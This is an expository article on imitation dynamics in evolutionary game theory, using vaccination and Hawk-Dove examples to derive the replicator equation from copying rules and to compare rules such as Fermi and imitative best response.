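# Imitation dynamics in evolutionary game theory: how strategies spread by payoff comparison, and where the framework is used

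## Games among many people, and how a choice spreads by copying

Imitation dynamics is a family of mathematical models in which people occasionally compare their results with someone else's and may copy that person's choice. The models belong to evolutionary game theory, the study of large populations whose members repeatedly face the same decision and whose results depend on what the others decide. Biologists started the field in the 1970s to explain fights between animals. Economists, epidemiologists and traffic researchers have since used it to study human behaviour.

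### The vaccine decision as a game

Parents deciding whether to vaccinate a child face a decision of this kind. The vaccine carries at least a small risk of side effects, real or perceived. Refusing it does harm only if the child catches the disease, which becomes less likely as other children become immune. Bauch and Earn (2004) concluded in *Vaccination and the theory of games* that once enough other people are immune, even the slightest risk from the vaccine outweighs the risk from infection. Parents who consider only their own child will then refuse the vaccine, and the disease may never die out.

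A strategy is one of the choices available to each person, here vaccinating or refusing. The population state, x, records the share of the population using each strategy. With two strategies one number is enough, so here x is the share vaccinated, or coverage. The payoff of a strategy, F, is what a person gets from using it given what everyone else is doing, with losses counted as negative. Sandholm's *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) opens with the example of commuters choosing a route to work. The payoff of a route is minus its delay, which depends on how many people take each road but not on who they are. Each commuter is too small to change the traffic alone.

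Putting a number on the payoff of refusing takes a model of the disease. The usual one sorts the population into three compartments: susceptible people (S), who can catch the disease, infected people (I), who can pass it on, and recovered people (R), who are immune for good. Textbooks trace it to a 1927 paper by Kermack and McKendrick, to the annoyance of Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, who point out that the 1927 model was far more general. Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*, restate the version Bauch and Earn used, in which births and deaths occur at the same rate μ and parents vaccinate a share x of newborns:

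dS/dt = μ(1 - x) - βSI - μS

dI/dt = βSI - γI - μI

dR/dt = μx + γI - μR

S, I and R are shares of the population, β is the transmission rate and 1/γ is the average length of an infection. The term βSI is the rate of new infections, so it is subtracted in the first equation and added in the second. Vaccinated newborns go straight into R, because the vaccine in this model always works.

How fast a disease spreads depends on the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible. In the equations above it equals β/(γ + μ). If a share s of the population is susceptible, one case infects R0 × s people, and cases decline when that product is below one. This happens when the immune share exceeds 1 - 1/R0, the herd immunity threshold. For an R0 of 2.5, the threshold is 60%. For measles, *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* gives the commonly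 cited R0 range of 12 to 18, which leads to the familiar target of 92% to 95% immunity. The paper adds that R0 varies widely from place to place.

Crossing the threshold does not end an outbreak. Diekmann and his co-authors stress that the many people already infected go on infecting others, though fewer than one each on average. The formula also assumes that immunity is spread evenly. When immunity comes from the epidemic itself, the people with the most contacts tend to catch the disease first, and their immunity blocks more transmission than average. *The disease-induced herd immunity level for Covid-19 is substantially lower* (2020) uses the same R0 of 2.5 and calculates a threshold of 43% instead of 60%.

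The payoffs now follow. Let r be the cost of vaccination relative to the cost of infection, so that r = 0.1 means the vaccine is a tenth as bad as the disease. Measured in units of one infection, vaccinating pays -r whatever the others do. Refusing pays -π(x), where π(x) is the chance that an unvaccinated child ever catches the disease when coverage is x. The equations supply this chance. In a steady state the infected share is constant, which requires S = 1/R0. Unvaccinated newborns join the susceptible compartment at rate μ(1 - x), and susceptible people die without ever having caught the disease at rate μ/R0. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the proportion who escape, so

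π(x) = 1 - 1/(R0(1 - x)).

With R0 = 2.5 and r = 0.1, an unvaccinated child has a one-in-three chance of infection at 40% coverage, and vaccinating is the better choice. At 58% coverage the chance is below 5%, and refusing is better. The two payoffs are equal at about 55.6% coverage. This is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which every strategy in use earns at least as much as every other strategy, so no parent could gain by switching alone.

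The general solution, x = 1 - 1/(R0(1 - r)), lies below the herd immunity threshold for any r above zero, which is Bauch and Earn's "slightest risk" in algebra. At 55.6% coverage, each child bears an expected cost of 0.1, vaccinated or not. At 60%, the disease would vanish, and the average cost would be 0.06 because vaccinated children would bear 0.1 and the others nothing. But this better state does not hold, since any one of the vaccinating parents could spare their child the 0.1 by refusing.

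Economists call this free riding, which means enjoying a benefit that other people provide. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens* defines it as the case where a person's cost is greater than their own benefit but less than the combined benefit to them and others. Tjikundi and Broom liken the situation to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by letting the other down, whatever the other does. The likeness is loose, because here the first parents to vaccinate gain from it, as long as r is below 0.6 in the example. The incentive to vaccinate disappears only once coverage is high.

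Real coverage is also often too low, though that alone is weak evidence for free riding. More than three-quarters of US states fell short of the 95% measles target among kindergarten children in the 2025-26 school year, according to KFF's *Kindergarten Routine Vaccination Rates Continue to Decline* (2026), and CBS News' *School vaccination rates inch down again to record low* reports that exemptions are at a record high. Parents who count on other people's immunity would produce such a trend, but so would parents who distrust the vaccine, and the game can represent distrust only as a larger r. The healthcare review finds that trust, social norms, mandates and misinformation affect real decisions alongside free riding.

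### Hawk and Dove

A simpler game, with no disease in it, serves better for comparing copying rules. Two animals meet over something both want. A Hawk fights for it, while a Dove makes a show and backs off if the other attacks. The numbers below are what the animal on the left earns:

| | Meets a Hawk | Meets a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | -1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

They come from a resource worth 2 and an injury costing 4. Two Doves share the resource. Two Hawks each have an even chance of winning it or getting hurt, which averages to -1. If animals meet at random, and x_H and x_D are the shares of Hawks and Doves, the expected payoffs are

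F_H = 2x_D - x_H and F_D = x_D.

Setting the two payoffs equal gives x_H = x_D, so the only Nash equilibrium is half Hawks and half Doves. With 20% Hawks, a Hawk earns 1.4 and a Dove 0.8. With 80% Hawks, a Hawk earns -0.4 and a Dove 0.2. The rarer strategy does better, much as refusing a vaccine does best when few others refuse. The equilibrium is again a poor one for the group, because everybody earns 0.5 but would earn 1 if all were Doves.

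### Reconsidering now and then, with an eye on the present

Every game of this type has at least one Nash equilibrium, but this doesn't explain how a population would reach one. The traditional explanation is that players fully understand the game and correctly anticipate what the others will do. Sandholm considers this too demanding for thousands or millions of players, and his alternative starts from two more modest assumptions.

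The first is inertia, which means that people reconsider only now and then, because choosing a route or a vaccine is one of many things they have to attend to. Inertia also prevents abrupt swings in the mathematical model. Suppose all the animals in a population with 20% Hawks reconsidered at the same instant and took the better-paying strategy. All would become Hawks and earn -1, then all would become Doves, and the population would flip back and forth forever. When only a few reconsider at a time, the state moves gradually and the payoffs change with it.

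The second assumption is myopia, meaning that people react to current payoffs without forecasting future ones. A myopic parent treats today's coverage as if it would last, although a child born today will be exposed for decades. Sandholm argues that the two assumptions support each other, because if everyone else adjusts slowly, what works now will probably keep working for a while. This defence is weaker where conditions change fast, as in an epidemic that doubles every few days. Some economists have kept the inertia but made people forward-looking, which leads to a different family of models.

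Ways of choosing a strategy differ greatly in how much a person must know. In the textbook form of copying, a person compares their own payoff with that of one other person. Some versions require only the person's own payoff. For example, someone dissatisfied with a poor result might adopt whatever strategy the next person they meet is using. Working out a best reply, the strategy with the highest payoff in the current state, requires knowing the current payoff of every strategy, including those that nobody nearby uses. These payoffs must be exact, because when two strategies have almost the same payoff, a tiny error can change which one appears better.

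Copying takes little effort, but a copier can only adopt a strategy that somebody else already uses. In a population of Doves, everybody earns 1 and sees others earning 1, so nobody switches, even though a single Hawk would earn 2. Someone working out a best reply would see at once that Hawk earns more.

In the vaccine example, the payoff -π(x) is an expected payoff, averaged over all unvaccinated children, but a parent can observe only a realised payoff, which depends on whether the neighbour's child fell ill. At the equilibrium computed above, where vaccinating and refusing are equally good on average, nine in ten unvaccinated children never catch the disease, and their parents seem to have done better than those who vaccinated. The models' predictions therefore depend heavily on whether people copy based on average payoffs or single outcomes.

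### From animal fights to social learning

These ideas were first used to explain animal conflict, not learning. In *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, Maynard Smith and Price (1973) asked why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. Male snakes of many species wrestle without using their fangs, and mule deer crash antlers but do not strike an opponent who turns his side to them. The accepted explanation was that restraint benefits the species. Maynard Smith and Price looked for an advantage to the individual. They ran 2,000 simulated contests for each pairing of five strategies, with payoffs standing for reproductive success. Among Hawks, a Hawk averaged -19.5, while a strategy called "Mouse", which runs from any serious attack, averaged +19.5. All-out fighting therefore could not last, but a strategy that fights by the rules until attacked and then hits back could. They called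 a strategy evolutionarily stable if, when most of a population uses it, no rare alternative reproduces better. As they acknowledged, the result depends on the numbers. Hawk would be stable if a single dangerous move injured the opponent nine times in ten instead of one in ten. The 1973 paper does not include the Dove, although Maynard Smith, in a recollection recorded by Web of Stories, said he invented the Hawk-Dove game in Chicago during the Vietnam War, when both words were in common use.

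Evolutionary stability is a test applied to a population at rest. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, described how a population changes over time, using what later writers named the replicator equation. Under this equation, a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the population average and shrinks when it earns less. They derived it by assuming that each individual keeps one strategy for life, that its offspring inherit the strategy, and that its payoff is the rate at which it has offspring. But near the start of the paper they give two reasons why a successful strategy might spread, and the first is that individuals "tend to switch to strategies that are doing well".

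Economists were slow to take up that remark. Sandholm (2007) writes in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that their early work stayed close to the biologists' picture of agents born with a fixed behaviour, and that they only later saw that models of the same form could describe people who choose their own behaviour. In the 1990s Helbing and Schlag each published a rule for copying other people that leads to Taylor and Jonker's equation without any births or deaths.

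## How copying leads to the replicator equation

Deriving an equation for a whole population from individual copying requires a precise rule for how people switch strategies and a count of the switches it causes. The rule, called a revision protocol, gives the rate ρ_ij at which a person using strategy i changes to strategy j, for each pair of strategies. This rate can depend on current payoffs and on the population state, so a protocol can describe copying, calculating a best reply, or almost any other way of choosing.

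Sandholm imagines that everyone carries an alarm clock that rings at random moments, independently of all the other clocks. When a clock rings, its owner reconsiders and may switch strategies. This gives the model inertia, since only a few clocks ring in any short stretch of time. If each clock rings once per unit of time on average, ρ_ij is the probability that a person using strategy i switches to j when their clock rings. The ringing rate can be chosen freely, because doubling it and halving the chance of switching at each ring produces the same number of switches on average.

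### Inflow minus outflow

Take a population of N people, a share x_i of whom use strategy i. During a short time dt, about N x_i dt of these people hear their clocks, and about N x_i ρ_ij dt of them change to j. Strategy i loses users to every other strategy in this way and gains users from every other strategy. Adding up the gains, subtracting the losses and dividing by N and dt gives

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j ρ_ji - x_i Σ_j ρ_ij

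where Σ_j means a sum over all strategies j. The first sum is the inflow into strategy i and the second is the outflow. This differential equation is the mean dynamic, so named because it describes the expected change. Each switch takes a person from one strategy and adds that person to another, so the shares always add up to one.

The game's payoffs and how people choose strategies both enter the equation through ρ, so two populations can play the same game but change differently. Sandholm credits Björnerstedt and Weibull's *Nash Equilibrium and Evolution by Imitation* (1996) and a 1995 book by Weibull with first deriving the population's equation from individual rules based on copying.

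### Copying in proportion to the difference

Under pairwise proportional imitation, a person whose clock rings meets someone at random. That other person uses strategy j with probability x_j. If j earns more than the person's own strategy i, the person copies it with a probability equal to the payoff difference, and otherwise changes nothing. In symbols,

ρ_ij = x_j [F_j - F_i]+

where [z]+ equals z when z is positive and zero when it is not. A difference of 0.6 leads to copying six times in ten, and a difference of 0.06 six times in a hundred. Differences above 1 would produce impossible probabilities, so in games with larger payoffs one first divides by the largest possible difference. This slows the process down but doesn't change its path.

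Putting this protocol into the mean dynamic gives

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j x_i [F_i - F_j]+ - x_i Σ_j x_j [F_j - F_i]+

Both sums now contain the product x_i x_j. A switch from j to i requires a meeting between a user of i and a user of j, and so does a switch from i to j. The two sums therefore combine into one:

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j ([F_i - F_j]+ - [F_j - F_i]+)

At most one of the two brackets differs from zero. If i earns 0.3 more than j, the brackets give 0.3 - 0 = 0.3. If i earns 0.3 less, they give 0 - 0.3 = -0.3. Either way the result is the plain difference F_i - F_j, although no individual ever copies a worse strategy:

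dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j (F_i - F_j)

The shares x_j add up to one, so the first part of the sum is just F_i. The second part, Σ_j x_j F_j, is the average payoff in the population, written F̄. This leaves

dx_i/dt = x_i (F_i - F̄)

which is the replicator equation of Taylor and Jonker. Dividing both sides by x_i shows that each strategy's share grows at a percentage rate equal to its payoff minus the average. Nobody in the population has to know that average. Each person compares two payoffs, and the average appears only because random meetings bring people into contact with every strategy in proportion to its share.

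With two strategies the equation simplifies further. If x is the share using the first one,

dx/dt = x(1 - x)(F_1 - F_2)

The factor x(1 - x) measures how often users of different strategies meet. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone uses the same strategy.

Dirk Helbing, then a physicist in Stuttgart, dates his discovery of this rule to 1992. He was studying the broader question of how behaviour changes when two people meet, using equations that resemble those for colliding gas particles. *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions* sets out his model, which includes imitation and two other reactions. In avoidance, a person drops a behaviour after meeting someone else who shows it, as a snob might. In compromise, a person who meets someone with a different behaviour adopts a third one. The replicator equation follows only if people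 neither avoid nor compromise, and imitate members of their own group in proportion to what they would gain by switching. Helbing limited imitation to the group because different groups may judge success by different standards.

In a later paper, *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations*, Helbing reduced the argument to four assumptions, which he calls plausible. People judge a strategy by its average payoff, compare their own with that of the person they meet, imitate, and do so in proportion to the difference in payoff. The first assumption is the most demanding, since people know what happened to them yesterday much better than what their strategy earns on average.

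### Hawks and Doves again

In the Hawk-Dove game of the previous section, a Hawk earns 1.4 and a Dove 0.8 when 20% of the animals are Hawks. Treat the animals as copiers, and the change in the Hawk share follows from three numbers. Doves make up 0.8 of the population, a Dove that reconsiders meets a Hawk with probability 0.2, and it copies the Hawk with probability 1.4 - 0.8 = 0.6. The Hawk share therefore grows by

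0.8 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.096

per unit of time, or almost ten percentage points. No Hawk turns into a Dove, because Doves earn less.

The "payoff minus average" form gives the same answer. The average payoff is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.92. A Hawk earns 0.48 more than that, so the Hawk share grows at a rate of 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.096. The Dove share changes at a rate of 0.8 × (0.8 - 0.92) = -0.096, so Doves lose exactly what Hawks gain.

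These numbers hold only for an instant, since each new Hawk makes life worse for the others. The difference between the two payoffs, (2x_D - x_H) - x_D, equals 1 - 2x, with x the share of Hawks, so the equation for every later moment is

dx/dt = x(1 - x)(1 - 2x)

Its solution from a starting point of 20% runs as follows.

| Time | Share of Hawks | Hawk payoff minus Dove payoff | Growth of the Hawk share per unit of time |
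|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.60 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 29.3% | 0.41 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 36.7% | 0.27 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 41.7% | 0.17 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 46.9% | 0.06 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 49.7% | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The Hawk share approaches its Nash equilibrium of one half but never reaches it. Close to equilibrium, the remaining distance shrinks by about 39% per unit of time, because the payoff advantage that makes Doves copy Hawks disappears as more Doves switch. A population that starts with 80% Hawks mirrors this path from above, and its Hawk share initially falls at the same rate of 0.096 per unit of time.

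A very rare strategy also spreads slowly, because there are few players to copy it from. With 1% Hawks, the payoff difference is 0.98, close to the largest possible in this game, but only one meeting in a hundred is with a Hawk. The Hawk share grows by less than one percentage point per unit of time at first, and it takes about 3.8 units to reach 20%. With no Hawks at all, x is zero and so is its growth, because there is no Hawk to copy.

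### How closely a real population follows the equation

The equation treats the Hawk share as a smoothly changing number, but a real population consists of individuals who switch one at a time, at random moments and partly by luck. Mathematicians had a general answer to this problem before evolutionary game theory existed. Kurtz (1970), in *Solutions of ordinary differential equations as limits of pure jump Markov processes*, noted that biologists, epidemiologists, physicists and chemists all use differential equations for processes that are discrete and random. Radioactive decay is a simple example, and the disease equations in the previous section are another.

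Sandholm states the result for games. For any period from time 0 to T and any margin of error, however small, a population that starts close enough to the starting point of a solution of the mean dynamic stays within that margin of the solution throughout, with a probability that approaches one as the population grows. The theorem requires the mean dynamic to have no sudden jumps in speed or direction. Pairwise proportional imitation meets this condition when payoffs vary smoothly with the population state.

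The reason is the law of large numbers, which also makes the share of heads in a million coin tosses very close to a half. In the Hawk and Dove example with 20% Hawks, the payoffs stay nearly constant over a tenth of a unit of time. During that time, about 1,000 animals in a population of 10,000 reconsider, and on average 96 Doves become Hawks. Chance makes this number vary by about 10 in either direction. In a population of 100, only about 10 animals reconsider, and on average one Dove becomes a Hawk, but quite often none or two do. The random variation is then as large as the average change. In a population of a million, it is about 1% of the average change.

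Benaïm and Weibull worked out how fast the risk of a large error falls. As Marmet (2013), in *Quasi-Stationary Distributions for Stochastic Approximation Algorithms with Constant Step Size*, restates their theorem, the probability of straying from the solution by ε or more at any time in the period is at most

2d exp(-cε²N)

once N is large enough. Here d is the number of strategies, and c is a positive constant that depends on the game, the protocol and the length of the period. Every doubling of N squares the exponential factor, taking it for instance from 0.1 to 0.01. Precision costs more, since halving the margin ε with the same confidence takes a population four times as large.

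Because c depends on the length of the period, the theorem gives no guarantee for all time. If every switch always has some chance of happening, a finite population will eventually visit every state, including ones far from where the equation leads. If individuals only copy others, chance can permanently eliminate a strategy, though Marmet shows that the expected time until this happens can grow exponentially with population size.

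For computer simulations in which a fraction of the population reconsiders at each step, the textbook chapter *Agent-based models vs ODE models* recommends the mean dynamic as an approximation when the population is large and that fraction is low. If many people reconsider in the same step, they all react to payoffs that their own switching is about to change.

Helbing studied a case in which the equation becomes misleading much sooner. Two pedestrians walking towards each other can pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left. Otherwise they have to stop. Neither side is inherently better, but a pedestrian does better by choosing the side most others choose. Helbing's pedestrians imitate successful others and sometimes change sides at random. If random changes are frequent, the population stays near an even split. If their rate is below a quarter of the advantage of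 matching (with one meeting per unit of time), the even split is unstable, so a small majority on one side grows. At a tenth of the advantage, about 89% of the population ends up on one side.

If a strategy's share starts at exactly one half, the equation predicts that it will stay there forever. In an actual population, a few chance switches tip the share to one side, and imitation then pushes it further. The average share across many such populations stays at 50%, even though hardly any of them is near it. Helbing's calculations suggest that the equation starts to give a wrong average when the typical spread in the number of people using a strategy exceeds about a fifth of the mean number. He also derived a corrected version that accounts for the spread and works until the spread reaches about a third of the mean, but it too fails once the populations have split into two groups that favor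 different strategies.

### Comparing what people happened to get

All the calculations so far used expected payoffs, as Helbing's first assumption requires, but real copiers mostly see realised payoffs. A Hawk that has just lost a fight to another Hawk looks unsuccessful even when Hawks do well on average.

Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1998, dealt with this case. Schlag, who also argues that proportional imitation is the best rule a copier can use, has people choose in rounds among actions with uncertain payoffs, much like players in front of a row of slot machines. After each round, everyone sees the action and the realised payoff of one other person, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. If all of them copy in proportion to the difference, a large population follows

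x_i (next round) = x_i + x_i (F_i - F̄)/w

for any fixed number of rounds, where w is the width of the range in which payoffs can fall. This is the replicator equation in steps, with expected payoffs in it, although nobody ever observed one.

Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, gives an elementary proof for people who play a game against each other. Everyone plays one opponent chosen at random and keeps the payoff from that single game. One person and one model are then drawn at random, and if the model earned more, the person copies with probability equal to the difference divided by Δ, the largest possible difference between a user of one strategy and a user of the other. Fontanari lists every way in which a given person can be using the first strategy one step later, such as not being drawn, or meeting someone with the same strategy, or meeting a better-paid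 user of the other one. Adding up the probabilities and letting the population grow makes the one-sided terms cancel, as they did above, and leaves

dx/dt = x(1 - x)(F_1 - F_2)/Δ

Fontanari calls the proof non-rigorous. Its main advantage over a widely cited 2005 proof is realism, since the older proof assumed that people compare average payoffs over many games and sometimes copy those who earn less.

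The Hawks and Doves show how the cancellation works. With 20% Hawks and random opponents, 4% of the population are Hawks that met a Hawk and earned -1, 16% are Hawks that met a Dove and earned 2, 16% are Doves that met a Hawk and earned 0, and 64% are Doves that met a Dove and earned 1. The largest payoff difference between a Hawk and a Dove is 2, so the chance of copying is half the difference between the two players' payoffs.

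| Switch | Chance of this meeting | Chance of copying | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove with 0 copies Hawk with 2 | 0.16 × 0.16 | 1 | 0.0256 |
| Dove with 1 copies Hawk with 2 | 0.64 × 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.0512 |
| Hawk with -1 copies Dove with 0 | 0.04 × 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.0032 |
| Hawk with -1 copies Dove with 1 | 0.04 × 0.64 | 1 | 0.0256 |

Doves now become Hawks at a rate of 0.0768 and Hawks become Doves at a rate of 0.0288. The Hawk share grows at a net rate of 0.048, half the earlier 0.096, because the rule divides every difference by 2. The population follows the same path at half the speed. Because many switches cancel each other out, there is more random movement, and a small population will stray further from the path.

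The same reasoning explains why coverage in the vaccine example stays constant at equilibrium, even though most refusers seem to have made the better choice. Vaccinating lowers a parent's payoff by 0.1, and one in ten unvaccinated children catches the disease, which lowers the payoff by 1. When a vaccinating parent meets a refuser, the refuser's child has stayed healthy nine times in ten, and the refuser's payoff is higher by 0.1. In the tenth case the child fell ill, and the vaccinating parent's payoff is higher by 0.9. Since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, proportional copiers switch in both directions equally often.

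This balance depends on people reacting nine times as strongly to a difference nine times as large. If they copied anyone who had done better, however small the margin, nine parents would stop vaccinating for each one who started. Fontanari notes that the derivation also fails for the Fermi rule, a popular alternative in which the chance of copying follows an S-shaped curve and people sometimes copy someone who earned less.

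## Other copying rules, and why they give different results

Pairwise proportional imitation is only one way to copy. People may also switch because they dislike their own result, because someone else looks successful, or because another person did even slightly better. Several of these rules also lead to the replicator equation. But the last, one of the most natural, can move a whole population to the worse of two options.

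Under most copying rules, a person whose clock rings meets one other person, who uses strategy j with probability x_j, and copies them with a probability r_ij that depends on payoffs. The rate of switching is then ρ_ij = x_j r_ij, and the mean dynamic becomes

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j (r_ji - r_ij)

The population's path depends only on the difference between the two copying probabilities, so two rules can differ greatly in how often people switch and still move the population in the same way.

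The table shows the main rules for copiers who compare expected payoffs. M and m are the highest and lowest payoffs in the game, and w = M - m.

| Rule | Switching rate ρ_ij | Payoffs the copier must know | Replicator equation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | x_j [F_j - F_i]+ / w | Own and the other person's | Yes, at speed 1/w |
| Copying out of dissatisfaction | x_j (M - F_i) / w | Own only | Yes, at speed 1/w |
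| Copying the successful | x_j (F_j - m) / w | The other person's only | Yes, at speed 1/w |
| Repeated sampling, Maynard Smith's version | x_j F_j / F̄ | Those of several people | Yes, at speed 1/F̄ |
| Imitative logit | x_j exp(K F_j) / Σ_k x_k exp(K F_k) | Those of several people | No |
| Fermi rule | x_j / (1 + exp(-K(F_j - F_i))) | Own and the other person's | Only approximately, when K is small |
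| Copy whoever earns more | x_j if F_j > F_i, otherwise 0 | Which of the two is higher | No |
| Imitative best response | 1 if j pays best among the strategies in use, otherwise 0 | Those of all strategies in use | No |

### Copying with one payoff

Someone who copies out of dissatisfaction looks only at their own result. The worse it is, the more likely they are to adopt the strategy of the next person they meet, however that person is doing. Putting this rule into the mean dynamic gives

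dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j [(M - F_j) - (M - F_i)] / w = x_i (F_i - F̄) / w

The highest payoff M cancels, leaving the replicator equation. In the Hawk-Dove game, M is 2 and w is 3. With 20% Hawks, a Dove earns 0.8 and copies a Hawk it meets with probability 0.4, while a Hawk earns 1.4 and copies a Dove it meets with probability 0.2. The Hawk share grows by 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.4 - 0.2) = 0.032 per unit of time. This is a third of the earlier 0.096 because the rule divides by 3.

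People who copy the successful instead respond only to the other person's payoff and ignore their own. Doves copy Hawks with probability 0.8, and Hawks copy Doves with probability 0.6. The difference is again 0.2, so the Hawk share also grows by 0.032, although switches are more than twice as frequent. Unlike proportional imitation, both rules let people adopt a strategy that earns less than their own.

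These results depend on the copying probability being linear in payoffs. Sandholm allows any rule in which people become less dissatisfied as their own payoff rises, or more attracted to another person's strategy as that person's payoff rises. A nonlinear response gives a different equation, but strategies with higher payoffs still have higher percentage growth rates.

### Repeated sampling and imitative best response

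A person may also keep meeting people until one of them seems worth copying. If the chance of accepting someone is proportional to their payoff, the person ends up with strategy j with probability x_j F_j / F̄. Everybody who reconsiders chooses afresh in this way, so

dx_i/dt = x_i F_i / F̄ - x_i = x_i (F_i - F̄) / F̄

Sandholm names this equation after Maynard Smith. Biologists call the random process behind it the frequency-dependent Moran process. In a single population, the equation follows the same path as the replicator equation at a different speed, but all payoffs must be positive. Adding 2 to every Hawk-Dove payoff makes them positive, and the Hawk share then grows by 0.033 when there are 20% Hawks. Adding 10 instead reduces the growth to 0.009, although nobody's incentives have changed. When two populations play against each other, such as buyers and sellers, each has its own average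 payoff and so its own speed. The combined path and the stability of an equilibrium can then differ from those under the replicator equation.

The imitative logit replaces the payoff in this rule with exp(K F), where K measures how strongly payoffs affect the choice. With 1% Hawks, the Hawk share grows by 0.0097 per unit of time under the replicator equation, compared with 0.016 under the imitative logit when K is 1 and 0.57 when K is 5. As K grows without limit, the rule becomes imitative best response, in which everybody who reconsiders adopts the best-paying strategy in use. The Hawk share x then grows at a rate of 1 - x, which is 0.99 with 1% Hawks. Starting from 20%, it reaches one half after about 0.47 units of time, whereas under the replicator equation it approaches one half but never reaches it.

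Like all copying rules, imitative best response cannot introduce a strategy that nobody uses. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls this the major difference between the smoothed versions of imitation and best response, which otherwise look very similar.

Copying rules can also involve meeting several people. Suppose someone meets three people and is equally likely to consider each different strategy they use, regardless of how many use it. A strategy with a 10% share is then considered 13.6% of the time. If the person considers only the strategy that most of the three use, the figure drops to 2.8%. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) studies such rules, which can systematically favour rare or common strategies. Under them, the shares can keep changing even when all strategies earn the same.

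### The Fermi rule

The Fermi rule takes its name from a formula in physics. A person using strategy i who meets a user of strategy j copies them with probability

1 / (1 + exp(-K(F_j - F_i)))

If the payoffs are equal, this probability is one half. With a difference of 0.6 and K = 1, the person with the lower payoff copies the other with probability 0.65, and the one with the higher payoff copies with probability 0.35. With K = 10, these become 0.998 and 0.002. When the selection intensity K is low, people copy nearly at random, and when it is high, they copy almost only those who earn more. Fontanari suggests allowing for mistakes because people in real life are uncertain, and cites problem-solving experiments in which a model with a noise term describes social learning best.

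With two strategies, the mean dynamic has one inflow and one outflow, (1 - x)ρ_21 - xρ_12, as *An Analysis of Logit Learning with the r-Lambert Function* (2024) writes it. Under the Fermi rule both terms contain x(1 - x). What remains is the difference between the two copying probabilities. Writing z for K(F_1 - F_2),

1/(1 + exp(-z)) - 1/(1 + exp(z)) = tanh(z/2)

and therefore

dx/dt = x(1 - x) tanh(K(F_1 - F_2)/2)

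The function tanh is close to its argument near zero, so when K is small, the equation is nearly the replicator equation multiplied by K/2. For large positive or negative arguments, tanh levels off at 1 or -1. It is zero only when the payoffs are equal, so the population comes to rest at the same states as under the replicator equation and moves in the same direction everywhere else, but at a different speed. With 20% Hawks, the Hawk share grows by 0.047 per unit of time when K is 1 and by 0.159 when K is 10.

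With three or more strategies, the copying rule can change the path the population takes. Suppose 80% of a population earn 1, 15% earn 2, and 5% earn -10. The average is 0.6, so under the replicator equation the largest group grows at a rate of 40%. Under the Fermi rule with K = 10, the lower earner in a comparison almost always copies the higher earner, and the reverse almost never happens. The largest group gains from the 5% below it and loses to the 15% above it, so it shrinks at a rate of 10%. The payoff of -10 lowers the average a great deal, but under the Fermi rule it has little more effect than a moderately low payoff would.

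### Comparing lucky and unlucky results

All of this assumes that people know what each strategy earns on average. When they compare realised payoffs instead, the shape of the copying rule determines how fast strategies gain or lose followers, and sometimes which ones gain.

Suppose a safe option always pays 0.5, and a risky one pays 0.6 with probability 0.7 and -1 with probability 0.3. The risky option averages only 0.7 × 0.6 - 0.3 × 1 = 0.12, but it does better than the safe one 70% of the time. If people copy whoever did better, safe users who meet risky ones switch with probability 0.7, and risky users who meet safe ones switch with probability 0.3. The risky option therefore gains users until nobody chooses the safe one. Its share rises from 10% to 90% in 11 units of time.

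Proportional copiers weigh these meetings by the size of the payoff difference. Seven times in ten, a safe user sees a risky user ahead by 0.1, which gives a flow of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 towards the risky option. Three times in ten, a risky user sees a safe user ahead by 1.5, which gives a flow of 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 towards the safe option. The net flow towards the safe option is 0.38, which equals the difference between the two means, 0.5 - 0.12.

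To turn these flows into probabilities, one divides by the range of payoffs, 1.6. The other two straight-line rules give the same net result:

| Rule | Safe user copies a risky one | Risky user copies a safe one | Net movement towards safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise proportional imitation | 4.4% | 28.1% | 23.75 points |
| Copying out of dissatisfaction | 6.25% | 30% | 23.75 points |
| Copying the successful | 70% | 93.75% | 23.75 points |
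| Copy whoever did better | 70% | 30% | -40 points |

The chapter *Mean Dynamics* derives this in general. For each of the first three rules, it obtains the same equation from realised payoffs as from expected ones, but for "copy whoever did better" the two equations differ.

The Fermi rule can go either way. With expected payoffs it always favours the safe option here. With realised payoffs, the net movement towards the risky option is proportional to

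0.7 tanh(0.05K) - 0.3 tanh(0.75K)

This is negative when K is small, and the population moves to the safe option. When K exceeds about 9.2, it is positive and the population moves to the risky one. Stronger selection leads people to the worse choice here because they react almost as strongly to a gain of 0.1 as to a loss of 1.5. The same effect could lower vaccine coverage, since refusing usually turns out well.

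Payoffs that depend on what others do can produce the same error. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) describes a game in which the first strategy earns 10 against itself and 0 against the second, while the second always earns 3. The first strategy earns more on average once more than 30% of people use it. At 40% it averages 4, but 60% of its users earn nothing. If people copy whoever did better, its share keeps falling from any starting point below 50%. Raising the top payoff from 10 to 300 would lower the break-even point to 1% but leave the tipping point at 50%.

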